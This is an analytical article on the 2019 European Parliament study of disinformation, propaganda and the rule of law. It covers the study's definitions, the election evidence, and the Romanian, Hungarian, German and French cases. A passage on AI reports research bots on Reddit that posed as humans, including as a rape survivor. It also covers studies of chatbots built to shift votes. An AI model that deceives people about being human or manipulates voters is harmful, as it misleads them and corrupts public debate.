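# The 2019 European Parliament study on disinformation, propaganda and the rule of law, by Judit Bayer and co-authors

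## The study and its definition of disinformation

The European Parliament's *Disinformation and propaganda* (2019) is a study of about 200 pages on how false and manipulative political content on social media affects democracy, fundamental rights and the rule of law in the European Union. The rule of law is the principle that independent courts hold those in power to rules set in advance. The authors also recommend actions for the EU and its member states, with particular attention to "platform providers", their term for services that organise and amplify users' posts.

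Parliament published the study on 28 February 2019, twelve weeks before the European elections that May. Its Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) had requested the study, and one of Parliament's policy departments commissioned it. These departments supply the committees with research, much of it from outside experts. Such studies are advisory. They express their authors' opinions and Parliament does not vote on them, so it is wrong to cite this one as a finding of the European Parliament.

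Russian operators bought Facebook advertisements during the 2016 American presidential campaign, and hackers leaked the emails of a French presidential campaign in 2017. In March 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Members of the European Parliament, who were about to face voters themselves, wanted a study of what the law could do about such practices.

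The study was written under a framework contract for expertise on fundamental rights, according to the *Disinformation and propaganda* project page of CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. CEPS also published the text as a Special Report (Bayer, Bitiukova and colleagues, 2019). Judit Bayer, a media lawyer at the Budapest Business School, edited it. Her co-authors were Natalija Bitiukova, a Lithuanian human rights lawyer; Petra Bárd, a legal scholar at the Central European University; Judit Szakács of that university's Center for Media, Data and Society; Alberto Alemanno, professor of EU law at HEC Paris; and Erik Uszkiewicz of the Hungarian Europe Society. Most of them had worked in Budapest, which probably helps explain why Hungary is among the examples.

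The study relied mostly on desk research. The authors read scholarship, official documents and a great deal of journalism, compared the election rules of 15 of the 28 states then in the EU, and held some interviews. They did not manage to reach Facebook or Google, which held the records of who had paid for which advertisement, which accounts were fake and who had seen what. They therefore had to rely on what others had already uncovered about the scale of the problem. They were better placed for legal analysis, much of which depends on how they define disinformation.

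### The definitions already in use

Bayer and her co-authors reject the phrase "fake news", as most specialists did by 2019. One reason is that the phrase has no settled meaning. *Notions of Disinformation and Related Concepts* (2021), a report by the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), cites a review of 34 academic articles in which "fake news" covered satire, parody, fabrication, manipulation, advertising and propaganda. Another reason is that politicians were using the phrase to attack news organisations whose coverage they disliked, and a policy against "fake news" would have adopted their language.

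Bayer and her co-authors start from a 2017 Council of Europe report in which Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan classify information by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false information shared without intent to harm. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to harm a person, group, organisation or country. Mal-information is genuine information shared to cause harm, and a typical example is private material made public.

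The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which reported in March 2018, needed a working definition for EU policy. It defined disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information designed, presented and promoted to cause public harm intentionally or for profit. The Commission published its own definition in April, and the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments that large platforms and advertisers presented that September, adopted it. This definition covers "verifiably false or misleading information" that may cause public harm and that someone produces and spreads either to make money or to deceive the public.

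These definitions differ in scope, although they look alike and the Code treats the Commission's and the Expert Group's as the same. Ó Fathaigh, Helberger and Appelman (2021), in *The perils of legally defining disinformation*, point out that the Expert Group's definition requires intent to harm or profit, while intent to deceive is enough under the Commission's. They also note that the profit motive greatly broadens both definitions. Read literally, either would cover any misleading advertisement, such as one for a miracle diet.

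### Four elements, in two versions

The study's definition is narrower in some directions and wider in others. In the introduction the authors treat disinformation and propaganda together and give them four features:

- Someone has designed the content to be false, manipulated or misleading (disinformation), or the content works by unethical persuasion techniques (propaganda).
- The people behind it intend to create insecurity, break up social cohesion, stir up hostility or disrupt democratic processes directly.
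- It concerns a matter of public interest.
- It often spreads by automated techniques that amplify its effect.

A table in the study sorts false information by two of these tests, subject and intended strategic effect, and a falsehood must meet both to count as disinformation. A malicious lie about a neighbour's marriage doesn't count because its subject is private. A newspaper's careless mistake about a minister meets the subject test but has no intended strategic effect. This definition improves on the Commission's because it keeps advertising law and private defamation law out of the discussion.

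| Definition | Content | Aim | Is profit enough? | Subject and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017 | False | To harm a person, group, organisation or country | No | Open |
| High-Level Expert Group, 2018 | False, inaccurate or misleading | To cause public harm | Yes | Open |
| Commission, 2018 | Verifiably false or misleading; may cause public harm | To deceive the public | Yes | Open |
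| The 2019 study | False, manipulated or misleading; for propaganda, unethical persuasion | To divide, frighten or disrupt democratic processes | No | Public interest; "often" automated |

The executive summary and the introduction define disinformation differently. In the summary, automated or aggressive dissemination is one of the elements that make something disinformation. In the introduction, it only "often" accompanies disinformation, so it cannot help decide a doubtful case. If someone forged a document about a candidate and ten thousand people passed it on by hand, it would be disinformation under the introduction's definition but not under the summary's.

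The summary and introduction are also inconsistent about whether disinformation must be false. The summary starts from false content, but in the introduction the authors say that falsity is not the decisive factor. The introduction's version fits better with the rest of the study, in which the authors want the law to regulate how platforms work and not what users say. The summary's version would be easier for a regulator to apply, because automation leaves traces in a company's records. The authors never choose between the two, and many people who use a Parliament study will have read only the summary.

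Propaganda is also difficult to define. As ERGA notes, Bayer and her co-authors warn against scholarly definitions broad enough to "equalise persuasion with manipulation", which would include legitimate campaigning. They prefer a definition from a 2017 declaration by the international special rapporteurs on freedom of expression, which describes propaganda as designed and carried out so as to mislead a population and to interfere with the public's right to know. That definition is based on intent rather than content. The study's own phrase, "unethical persuasion techniques", is less exact, because people who agree on all the facts of a campaign can still disagree about whether it was unethical.

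### Harm without falsehood

The most original idea in this part of the study is aggressive informational practices, the authors' term for ways of spreading content that do harm whether or not the content is true. Examples include paid trolls who pose as ordinary citizens, bots (programs that run accounts automatically) that make an opinion look more popular than it is, and targeted advertising that sets groups against one another. Later in the study, the authors propose a criminal rule against such practices.

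This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a statement is true, so the state does not become the judge of political truth. Someone who controls a thousand accounts deceives readers even if every post is accurate, because readers believe they are hearing from a thousand people.

The idea applies less consistently than the authors suggest. Fake accounts are a matter of conduct, and someone with access to the data can establish that they exist without reading any posts. But to call an advertisement "divisive", somebody has to read it and judge its message, which brings back the judgement of content that the concept was meant to avoid. Some bots are also harmless, such as those that post earthquake warnings, and ordinary parties and charities target their advertising too. The wrong seems to lie in concealing who is speaking or how many they are, and a definition based on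 concealment would have been more precise.

### The definition and the study's own cases

The easiest case is a cloned web page from the 2017 French presidential campaign. Someone copied the site of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* and added an invented story that Saudi Arabia was financing Emmanuel Macron. The content was deliberately false, the subject was a national election, and it is hard to think of an innocent motive. But even here the summary's version of the definition leaves something to prove, because the page would be a forgery whether or not bots had spread it.

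One Twitter user wrongly reported that a voting machine was "rigged". The claim was false and of obvious public interest, but it was an honest mistake, so it counts as misinformation. If an organised network finds the tweet, knows that it is wrong and spreads it to discredit the election, the same words become disinformation. The label depends on what the person spreading the claim knows and intends, which is a problem for a platform whose moderators see only the text. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues find the same weakness in the three older definitions, which all seem to assume a single actor when there is usually a chain of them.

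The emails from Macron's campaign that hackers published two days before the run-off of 7 May 2017 are harder to classify. They were largely genuine, though the campaign said that forgeries had been mixed in, which makes them mal-information in Wardle and Derakhshan's scheme. Whether they also fall under the study's definition depends on whether it requires false content. If it does, only the forgeries qualify. If it doesn't, the timing and the evident aim of upsetting an election might bring in the whole leak. Yet journalists also publish genuine private documents on matters of public interest, sometimes shortly before a vote and knowing that the story will hurt a candidate. Only the intention to disrupt democracy rather than inform it separates the two cases, and the definition offers no way to check a leaker's claim to the better motive.

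Russian operators paid for one advertisement that supported Beyoncé and another that attacked her, each aimed at people likely to agree with it. Neither had to contain a false statement. Liking or disliking a pop star is an opinion, so a fact-checker who looked at either advertisement alone would have had nothing to correct. The deception was that one hidden buyer was paying for both sides of a quarrel. The study's definition of "propaganda" covers this case, but Wardle and Derakhshan's definition of "disinformation" does not, because it requires false information. An ordinary user saw one advertisement, and only the platform could see both along with the customer's name.

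Another of the study's examples is posts that tell a minority one thing and the majority the opposite. Candidates have always told farmers and city-dwellers different things, but with micro-targeting (the use of personal data to show different messages to narrowly chosen groups), neither audience can see what the other is told. That is a good reason to make advertisers disclose their messages. Whether the messages are also propaganda again depends on what counts as unethical, and under a strict standard, messages from a fair number of respectable parties could qualify.

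The study leaves out rumours about vaccines. Its definition justifies excluding a frightened parent who repeats one, because the parent has no strategic aim. It does not justify excluding an organised campaign that uses vaccine stories to turn people against their governments. The definition's four elements could have covered organised health falsehoods, so the study's examples are narrower than its definition. Both the Expert Group and the Commission had counted threats to health as public harm. In April 2020, fourteen months after the study came out, Parliament adopted a resolution that called disinformation about COVID-19 a major public health problem.

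The study's definition most clearly excludes false stories that people invent only for money. In 2016 young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran websites full of invented news about American politics because the clicks brought advertising income. Under the study's definition, their stories were not disinformation because they had no strategic political aim, although a voter who believed one was just as misled as if a foreign government had written it. There is a case for this exclusion, given the problems that including the profit motive causes in the Commission's definition. But it makes the category depend on the writer's motive, while the study is about the effect on the public. The concept of aggressive informational practices covers part of the gap, since it includes people who use fake accounts to make money, though not those who only write a catchy headline and wait for clicks.

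The study also excludes offline propaganda and hate speech from its scope, but it discusses examples of both. The Hungarian government's campaign, which it cites as evidence of harm, ran on billboards. The incitement against the Rohingya, the Muslim minority that Myanmar's army drove out in 2017, did spread on Facebook, but much of it was plainly hate speech. One can defend using these cases as background, since real campaigns cross such boundaries. Still, two of the gravest examples in the study fall outside its own definition, so they are not proof of what online disinformation does by itself.

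### Could a definition like this become law?

The ERGA report lists public interest and strategic dissemination as elements the study added to existing definitions of disinformation. Ó Fathaigh, Helberger and colleagues call both elements "glaringly missing" from the three influential definitions. These two assessments are not fully independent, because Ó Fathaigh and Helberger also co-wrote the ERGA report.

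Bayer and her co-authors compare the definitions of Wardle and Derakhshan, the Expert Group and the Commission on factual character, harm, intent, profit and dissemination. They mainly warn that all three are too broad and loosely specified to serve as legal categories. In their view, "disinformation" can only mark out a field of policy. The concern is practical because, although only Lithuania had a statutory definition of the word ("intentionally disseminated false information"), ten of the other member states they examined already had laws on false news or false information that overlapped with it, several carrying prison sentences. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called disinformation an "extraordinarily elusive concept to define in law" and feared that governments would use the vagueness to decide for themselves which false statements were mistakes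 and which were lies.

*Truth, intention and harm* (Appelman, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues that falsity and intent are both the wrong foundations for a definition of disinformation. Most contested political claims are hard to disprove outright, freedom of expression protects many untrue statements, and a state that rules on such claims is moving towards an official truth. Intent is hard to prove against the first publisher and almost impossible to prove against the people who share a story afterwards, many of whom believe it or simply want to show which side they are on. The 2019 study's definition is not one of the three the paper criticises, and it was written to describe a subject for research, which is less demanding than drafting an offence. Its two extra tests would also narrow a law considerably, but the basic objection still applies to it.

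Bayer and her co-authors had partly addressed this by loosening the tie to falsity, but they relied more on intent, which is nearly always the deciding element in the cases above. Appelman and colleagues would instead ask how far a statement endangers rights that the law already protects. They would reserve strong measures, such as criminal law or compulsory deletion, for severe and imminent danger. For the great majority of doubtful claims, they would keep the state out and rely on visible warnings and support for journalism. They concede that concrete harm from such content is very difficult to establish, so their test replaces the problem of proving intent with the problem of proving harm. It would hardly help with the Beyoncé advertisements, because it is hard to say what damage one pair of them did, or to whom.

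Parliament published an update in 2021, written by a partly new team. In *Disinformation and propaganda*, Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues (2021) report that between January 2019 and January 2021 disinformation increasingly merged with genuine content and its sources became harder to identify. These changes made the older definition harder to apply. They also use the term "manipulative propaganda", where "manipulative" is meant to exclude honest persuasion. They found that the effects were strongest when people with high political authority, whom citizens trusted, spread the content. A head of government with millions of followers can do this without bots or paid trolls.

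## How disinformation is said to damage the rule of law

Bayer and her co-authors do not claim that a false post weakens a court directly. In their argument the damage passes through elections:

1. Manipulation distorts public debate, so voters no longer choose on a shared basis of information.
2. A party may win an election that way.
3. Once in power, that party can dismantle the courts, the independent media and other checks on it.
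4. This is hard to reverse, so a democracy must defend itself beforehand.
5. The EU must help, because some national governments profit from the manipulation and have no reason to stop it.

The claim about public debate does not depend on the election result, because voters can be wronged even if nobody changes their mind. The claim that a party may win through manipulation is true only if manipulation affects votes. If it doesn't, the rest of the argument describes what authoritarian governments do after winning by other means.

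### Why distorted debate would be a legal harm

Bayer and her co-authors describe a "triangular" relationship between democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. Each depends on the other two. Elections mean little unless people can speak and publish freely, those freedoms offer little protection without courts to enforce them, and independent courts rarely last long under a government that no election can remove.

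Not everyone accepts the triangle's link between democracy and the rule of law. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1977 that an undemocratic state could satisfy the rule of law better than some democracies do, because the rule of law concerns how a state applies its rules, not who chose them. On that view, a country could have badly manipulated elections and still have sound courts. The study has a legal basis for joining democracy, the rule of law and human rights, because the EU treaties list them together as founding values. But the triangle only shows that damage to one side can spread to the others, not how likely that is or how long it takes.

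Bayer and her co-authors also argue that micro-targeting harms both the people who see a message and those who do not. People who see it do not know which of their personal data was used to target them, while everyone else is unable to check the message, answer it or hold the candidate to it later. A public archive of advertisements would largely remedy the harm to people outside the audience, but it would do much less for those inside it, who would still be reading something built around their anxieties.

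### The evidence on votes

Bayer and her co-authors concede that nobody has proved a causal effect of disinformation on votes, but argue that states regulated the mass media without such proof. This is true, and courts have accepted it. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight, without requiring evidence that any advertisement had swung an election. The precedent is limited, however, because broadcasting frequencies were scarce, which gave states a separate reason to regulate who used them, and because the rules mostly bound a few licensed companies. Precaution can justify making a platform disclose its advertisers, but it is a weaker basis for the criminal penalties that the study also proposes.

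Bayer and her co-authors cite Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), who found that Americans over 65 shared seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest adults. *Less than you think* combined a survey with records of what the respondents had shared on Facebook during the 2016 campaign, so it did not rely on people's memory of their own behaviour. Its main finding was that such sharing was rare. More than 90% of the people in the sample shared no links to fake news sites, as the NYU Center for Data Science reported. Even among the over-65s, only 11% shared a hoax, against 3% of those aged 18 to 29, according to a summary by NewsLab. The sevenfold difference is real, but it is a multiple of a small number, so citing it alone gives a false picture of older voters.

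Sharing is also a poor measure of exposure, since one person's post may reach hundreds of others. The figures are old, and Guess and Nagler (2019) warned in *Who was most likely to share fake news in 2016* that much had probably changed in two years, partly because Facebook had acted against such content.

Later research has come closer to measuring the effects of disinformation. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users before the 2016 election and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users received 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Most of them were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

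In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the vote. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, and many asked for money. These findings weaken the popular view that micro-targeting is an effective way to convert voters. They don't rule out an effect of a few tenths of a point, which can decide a close election, and because the experiment removed both sides' advertisements, their effects could have cancelled out. The experiment also didn't test the effects of unpaid posts or fake accounts.

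Conversation with an AI model appears to be more persuasive than advertising. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which voters discussed a real election with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about a point and a half towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points. These effects are large by the standards of campaign research, but the participants had agreed to a political conversation, which most people scrolling through a feed have not.

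So the evidence does not support the second step of the argument when applied to practices already established in 2019, but it makes that step more plausible for one that had barely begun.

### The campaigns in the study

The European cases in the study are mixed, and Bayer and her co-authors report them fairly. In France, Macron won the run-off with about 66% of the vote two days after his campaign's emails were leaked. The electoral commission had asked the media not to publish the material, and the legal ban on campaigning began within hours of its release. The margin was too large for the leak to have decided the election, but it may still have influenced some voters. In an experiment with 2,480 French voters, reported in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (2020), Barrera, Guriev and colleagues found that reading Marine Le Pen's misleading claims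 about migrants made participants more inclined to vote for her. Corrections improved their knowledge of the facts but did not undo her gain in support. The claims were public statements by a well-known candidate, so the effect did not depend on bots or fake accounts.

In Germany, hackers took a large quantity of data from the Bundestag in 2015, and officials expected it to be published before the September 2017 election. Nobody published it. Germany is weak evidence for either side, because the attack people feared most did not happen and the election does not show how voters would have reacted to it.

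Italian disinformation sites reached few people, according to *Measuring the reach of "fake news" and online disinformation in Europe* (Fletcher, Cornia and colleagues, 2018). None of the false news sites studied in Italy or France reached more than 3.5% of the online population in an average month of 2017, and most reached less than 1%. By comparison, the website of *La Repubblica* reached about half of Italian internet users. On Facebook, however, a few false news sites drew as many reactions and comments as established newspapers, or more.

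Hungary matters most to the argument because the messages came from the government itself. From 2015 it ran billboards, questionnaires and advertisements that linked migrants to crime and terrorism, and surveys recorded a rise in xenophobia. Bayer and her co-authors cannot show that the campaign caused the rise. In 2015 people filed about 177,000 asylum applications in Hungary, and television showed crowds at Budapest's main railway station, so opinion might have hardened anyway. An October 2016 referendum on the EU's plan to distribute asylum seekers also suggests that the campaign's influence was limited. More than 98% of the valid votes supported the government's position, but well over half of the electorate did not vote, and the result was legally void.

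### From winning power to removing the checks on it

After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, it rewrote the constitution, narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, created a new media authority and redrew the constituencies. This supports the study's claim about what a party can do in office, but not its claim about how such a party gets there. Fidesz won after a financial crisis and years of anger at a Socialist prime minister who had admitted, in a genuine leaked recording, that his government had lied "morning, noon and night". Social media played little part, and Fidesz gained control of much of the press after the election.

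In Hungary, the sequence was nearly the reverse of the one in the study. A party won power, then captured the media and used them for propaganda. That would still harm the rule of law, because propaganda can keep a government in office after it has weakened the courts. But it would require a different remedy, because rules for platforms would not affect the public broadcaster or the state's advertising budget, which were the Hungarian government's main instruments.

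A table in the study ranks threats by who sends the message and whom it targets. The sender matters because a foreign power can only disrupt a campaign, while a national government can also appoint judges afterwards and directs the authorities that would investigate. The study therefore concludes that the EU has to act, because some member states will not. The usual objection is that elections are a national matter over which the EU has little power. The treaty procedure for states that breach the EU's founding values also suggests that the EU's power is limited. Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018, and the other governments never brought it to a decision while Orbán was in office.

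### Militant democracy

The study's claim that a democracy must defend itself in advance draws on militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer in exile in the United States, named the doctrine in 1937. He thought fascism had no serious body of ideas and was mainly a technique for winning power by stirring up emotion. He thought it succeeded because democracies extended every freedom to people who meant to end them. He recommended bans on private militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and was willing to suspend fundamental rights for a time if nothing else would work. West Germany's 1949 constitution adopted part of the doctrine and allows the Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order.

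Loewenstein's argument applies imperfectly to disinformation. The movements he opposed marched in uniform and had membership lists, whereas networks of false accounts are designed to hide who runs them. A court can examine a party's programme and hear its defence, but there may be no one to appear on behalf of anonymous accounts. The study also proposes much milder remedies than Loewenstein did, drawing more on his reason for acting early than on his methods.

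The main objection to defensive measures dates from 1932, when the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that a democracy that defends itself by force against the will of the majority has ceased to be one. A more practical objection is that whoever holds power decides who the enemies of democracy are. At the end of 2023 the Hungarian parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence on politics, and among its first targets were the anti-corruption group Transparency International and the investigative news site *Átlátszó*. The study proposes tying defensive measures to fundamental rights and independent courts, which is sound while the courts are independent but fails in the countries of greatest concern in the study.

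### Romania: defending an election by cancelling it

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, led the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents declassified by the president described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described one user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

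The Romanian case seems to match the study's scenario almost exactly. It involved hidden money and artificial popularity, which were wrong whether or not any given video was false. It also shows the gap in the causal argument, because nobody knew how many votes the accounts had won. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, advised that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It also noted that an online campaign's influence on voters is hard to prove. The origin of the campaign was also less clear than it first seemed. The Romanian news site *Snoop* reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

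The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, held in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, took 41% in the first round, slightly more than the 37% that the two men had won together in November. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, then won the run-off with nearly 54%. Anger at the annulment may have helped Simion, so the two first-round results are not fully comparable. Still, the far-right vote did not fall under closer supervision, which suggests that the TikTok accounts probably did not create the demand for a nationalist, though they may well have decided which one came first. The annulment also damaged the rule of law, because the court cancelled millions of valid votes on evidence that the public could see only in part.

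### Hungary in 2026

By April 2026 Fidesz had won four elections in a row, and most of the country's media supported it. Its campaign presented the opposition as a tool of Brussels and Kyiv that would drag Hungary into war. It also used a fake AI-generated video, circulated by Orbán's political director in autumn 2025, in which Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition Tisza party, appeared to promise pension cuts. On 12 April Tisza won more than two-thirds of the seats. Orbán conceded the same evening, and Magyar became prime minister in May.

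The result counts against any strong version of the study's argument. After sixteen years of control over courts, media and electoral law, the government could still be voted out, and a very large propaganda effort could not outweigh a weak economy and a series of scandals. A defender of the study can answer that the same methods may have helped Fidesz win in 2014, 2018 and 2022, and that sixteen years is a long time to wait for a correction. The size of the victory also mattered, because Fidesz had written many of its reforms into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. With a smaller majority, Tisza would have had to govern under those laws. It reached two-thirds partly because the electoral system Fidesz designed favours the largest party.

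In Poland, the government that replaced the Law and Justice party in December 2023 lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes, and it made slow progress in repairing the courts. The damage done after such a party wins can therefore fairly be called hard to reverse, but not irreversible.

### What the authors expected from AI

Near its end, the study anticipates three developments: convincing deepfake video and audio, automated targeting, and enough machine-generated speech to crowd out human voices. This took some foresight in February 2019, when chatbots that could hold a long political conversation were still years away.

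Deepfakes have had less effect on elections than many people feared. Two days before Slovakia's election of September 2023, a fabricated recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. The party lost, but nobody can attribute the result to the recording because so much else was happening at the time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of the cases they collected from elections around the world were not meant to deceive. Many of these were satire or open uses such as translating a candidate's speech. They argued that ordinary editing or an actor would have worked about as well for most of the deceptive ones.

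The study's warning about automated targeting seems to focus on the wrong feature. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their effect. Further training for persuasiveness and instructing the model to fill its answers with facts and evidence helped most. The most persuasive models were also less accurate. A persuasive model may therefore need very little personal data, which is a problem for a policy that concentrates on data protection.

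The prediction about machine-made speech has held up best, at least for quantity. The marketing company Graphite (2025) classified 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that about half of new ones were AI-generated by late 2024. But it also found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results, so AI-generated articles did not get attention in proportion to their number. AI passing as human is a more serious problem for public debate than the volume of AI text. Over several months around the start of 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum, some of them in the voice of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's members did not notice until the researchers told its moderators.

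## National laws and the Code of Practice

By early 2019, European governments had responded to disinformation in many ways, without proof that manipulation changes votes. Bayer and her co-authors place these responses on a scale of state involvement. Under state intervention, a legislature sets duties and penalties for breaking them. Under co-regulation, companies work out the details within a framework that a public authority supervises. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and report on how well they follow them.

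### The hosting exemption

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 was the basis for national laws on platforms. It exempts a company that stores users' content from liability for that content as long as the company does not know it is illegal. Once the company knows, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. Lawyers call this practice notice-and-takedown because companies usually learn of illegal content from complaints. The directive also forbids member states to make these companies monitor everything their users post.

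A host may have to pay damages if it leaves an illegal post online, but loses at most an annoyed user if it deletes a lawful one, so it has a financial reason to delete when in doubt. The directive also does not require the host to inform whoever wrote the post or hear their defence. The study recommends notice-and-notice, which would partly close this gap.

Notice-and-takedown applies only to illegal content, and most disinformation is legal. No complaint could have forced Facebook to remove the Beyoncé advertisements. A government that wanted platforms to act against political falsehoods therefore had to make the falsehoods illegal or regulate something other than the message.

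### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect on 1 January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million users in the country. It did not make any new content illegal, but covered 22 existing offences, including defamation, incitement to hatred and calls for violence. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and normally seven days to deal with other unlawful content, or longer if the decision depended on disputed facts or the network referred the case to an outside self-regulatory body. Networks could be fined up to €50 million for systematically failing to handle complaints properly, but not for a single wrong decision.

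The Act covers false stories only if they break another law, such as the law on defamation, so the usual discussion of it as a law on fake news is misleading. It might cover an invented story that a minister takes bribes, but not one about what the EU plans to do with pensions, however many people believed it.

Bayer and her co-authors share the common criticism that such a law pushes platforms to delete lawful posts. The Act did worsen the imbalance in the directive. As Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018) point out in *NetzDG-Berichte*, platforms faced heavy fines for removing too little but no legal consequence for removing too much. The Act also required company staff to apply criminal law quickly. In *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, Heldt (2019) objects that the government explains "manifestly" unlawful content as content that needs no in-depth examination, but never says where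 an in-depth examination begins.

### What the removal figures can show

The Act made networks that received more than 100 complaints a year publish half-yearly reports. The study reproduces figures from the first round, which cover January to June 2018, in its Table 10. It took them from Gollatz and colleagues, and two of them are wrong. The table gives YouTube 241,827 reported items, an error already present in the source, where the correct number, as Heldt gives it, is 214,827. It also puts Google+'s removal rate at 26.1% instead of 46.1%. These are the corrected figures:

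| Platform | Items reported | Removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 | 46.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |
| Total | 484,118 | 88,581 | 18.3% |

Platforms therefore left more than four fifths of the reported items online, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that they would delete whatever anyone complained about. Echikson and Knodt (2018) had already concluded in *Germany's NetzDG* that the law's effects fell between what its supporters hoped and what its critics feared. The think tank CEPS published their paper three months before the Parliament study appeared, so this evidence was available to Bayer and her co-authors.

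Even so, the figures don't show whether platforms removed lawful posts, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the reported posts were illegal. If a tenth of the posts reported to Twitter were illegal, a removal rate of 10.8% would look about right, but Twitter could have reached the same rate by deleting mostly lawful posts and leaving the illegal ones up. Someone would have to read a sample of the posts to tell the difference, and the companies published only totals.

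Platforms also checked complaints against their own community guidelines first and applied German law only to posts that passed. Heldt thinks they preferred this order because it let them delete a post worldwide in one step. If a company had tightened its guidelines out of fear of the Act, it would have removed lawful posts as ordinary guideline breaches. Many of these removals would be missing from the table, because nobody had filed a complaint under the Act.

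The platforms counted complaints differently and did not make them equally easy to file. YouTube and Twitter put the legal complaint form next to each post. Facebook put it behind a link beside its company information and warned users that a false statement could be punishable. Facebook received 886 complaints in six months, some of them about several items, while Twitter received more than 250,000. Facebook's total reflects the position of the link more than the behaviour of its users. The best-known penalty under the Act, a €2 million fine that the German authorities imposed on Facebook in July 2019, was for under-reporting complaints in its transparency report, not for failing to remove posts.

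Researchers who looked at content instead of totals found evidence that platforms leave illegal material up and remove lawful material. For *Tech Companies Failing To Comply With Germany's NetzDG Law, Study Finds*, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, reported extremist material that it considered clearly illegal to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which removed only 43.5% of it. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube and found that most were lawful. But page owners and commenters can also delete comments, and platforms ban plenty of lawful material, such as spam, for their own reasons. The law does give platforms an incentive to delete too much, but the size of that incentive is unknown.

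Germany amended the Act in 2021 so that users could ask a platform to reconsider a decision, addressing one of the main complaints about it. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a similar Austrian law, that a member state could not impose general duties of this kind on platforms established in another member state. This was a wider problem for the Act because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Germany repealed nearly all of the Act in May 2024 because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on platforms, had replaced it.

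### France and Italy: judging the falsehood

A French law of December 2018 targets false information itself. In the three months before a national election, a candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge to stop the spread of a false claim. The judge must rule within 48 hours. The claim must be inaccurate or misleading, likely to affect the vote, and spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council narrowed the law by requiring that both the falsity and the risk to the vote be obvious, and by excluding opinion, parody and mere exaggeration.

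These conditions resemble the version of the definition in the study's executive summary, which requires automated or aggressive spreading. They exclude a lot, as the first case showed. On 1 May 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that demonstrators had attacked a Paris hospital, although most appeared to have entered the grounds to escape tear gas. Two Communist politicians asked a court to order Twitter to remove the tweet. The court refused, finding that the minister had exaggerated a real event and that nobody had shown that the tweet was spread artificially.

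The same law required large platforms to publish who had paid for advertising on matters of public debate. In April 2019 Twitter blocked a French government voter registration campaign, which was lawful, because complying with the requirement looked troublesome. It reversed the decision after protests. In 2020 France went further with a law against online hatred that required platforms to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours. The Constitutional Council struck down that requirement because it would encourage platforms to delete lawful posts, and did not ask for removal statistics to support this reasoning. The 48-hour procedure of 2018 remains in French electoral law, but platforms are now regulated mainly under the DSA.

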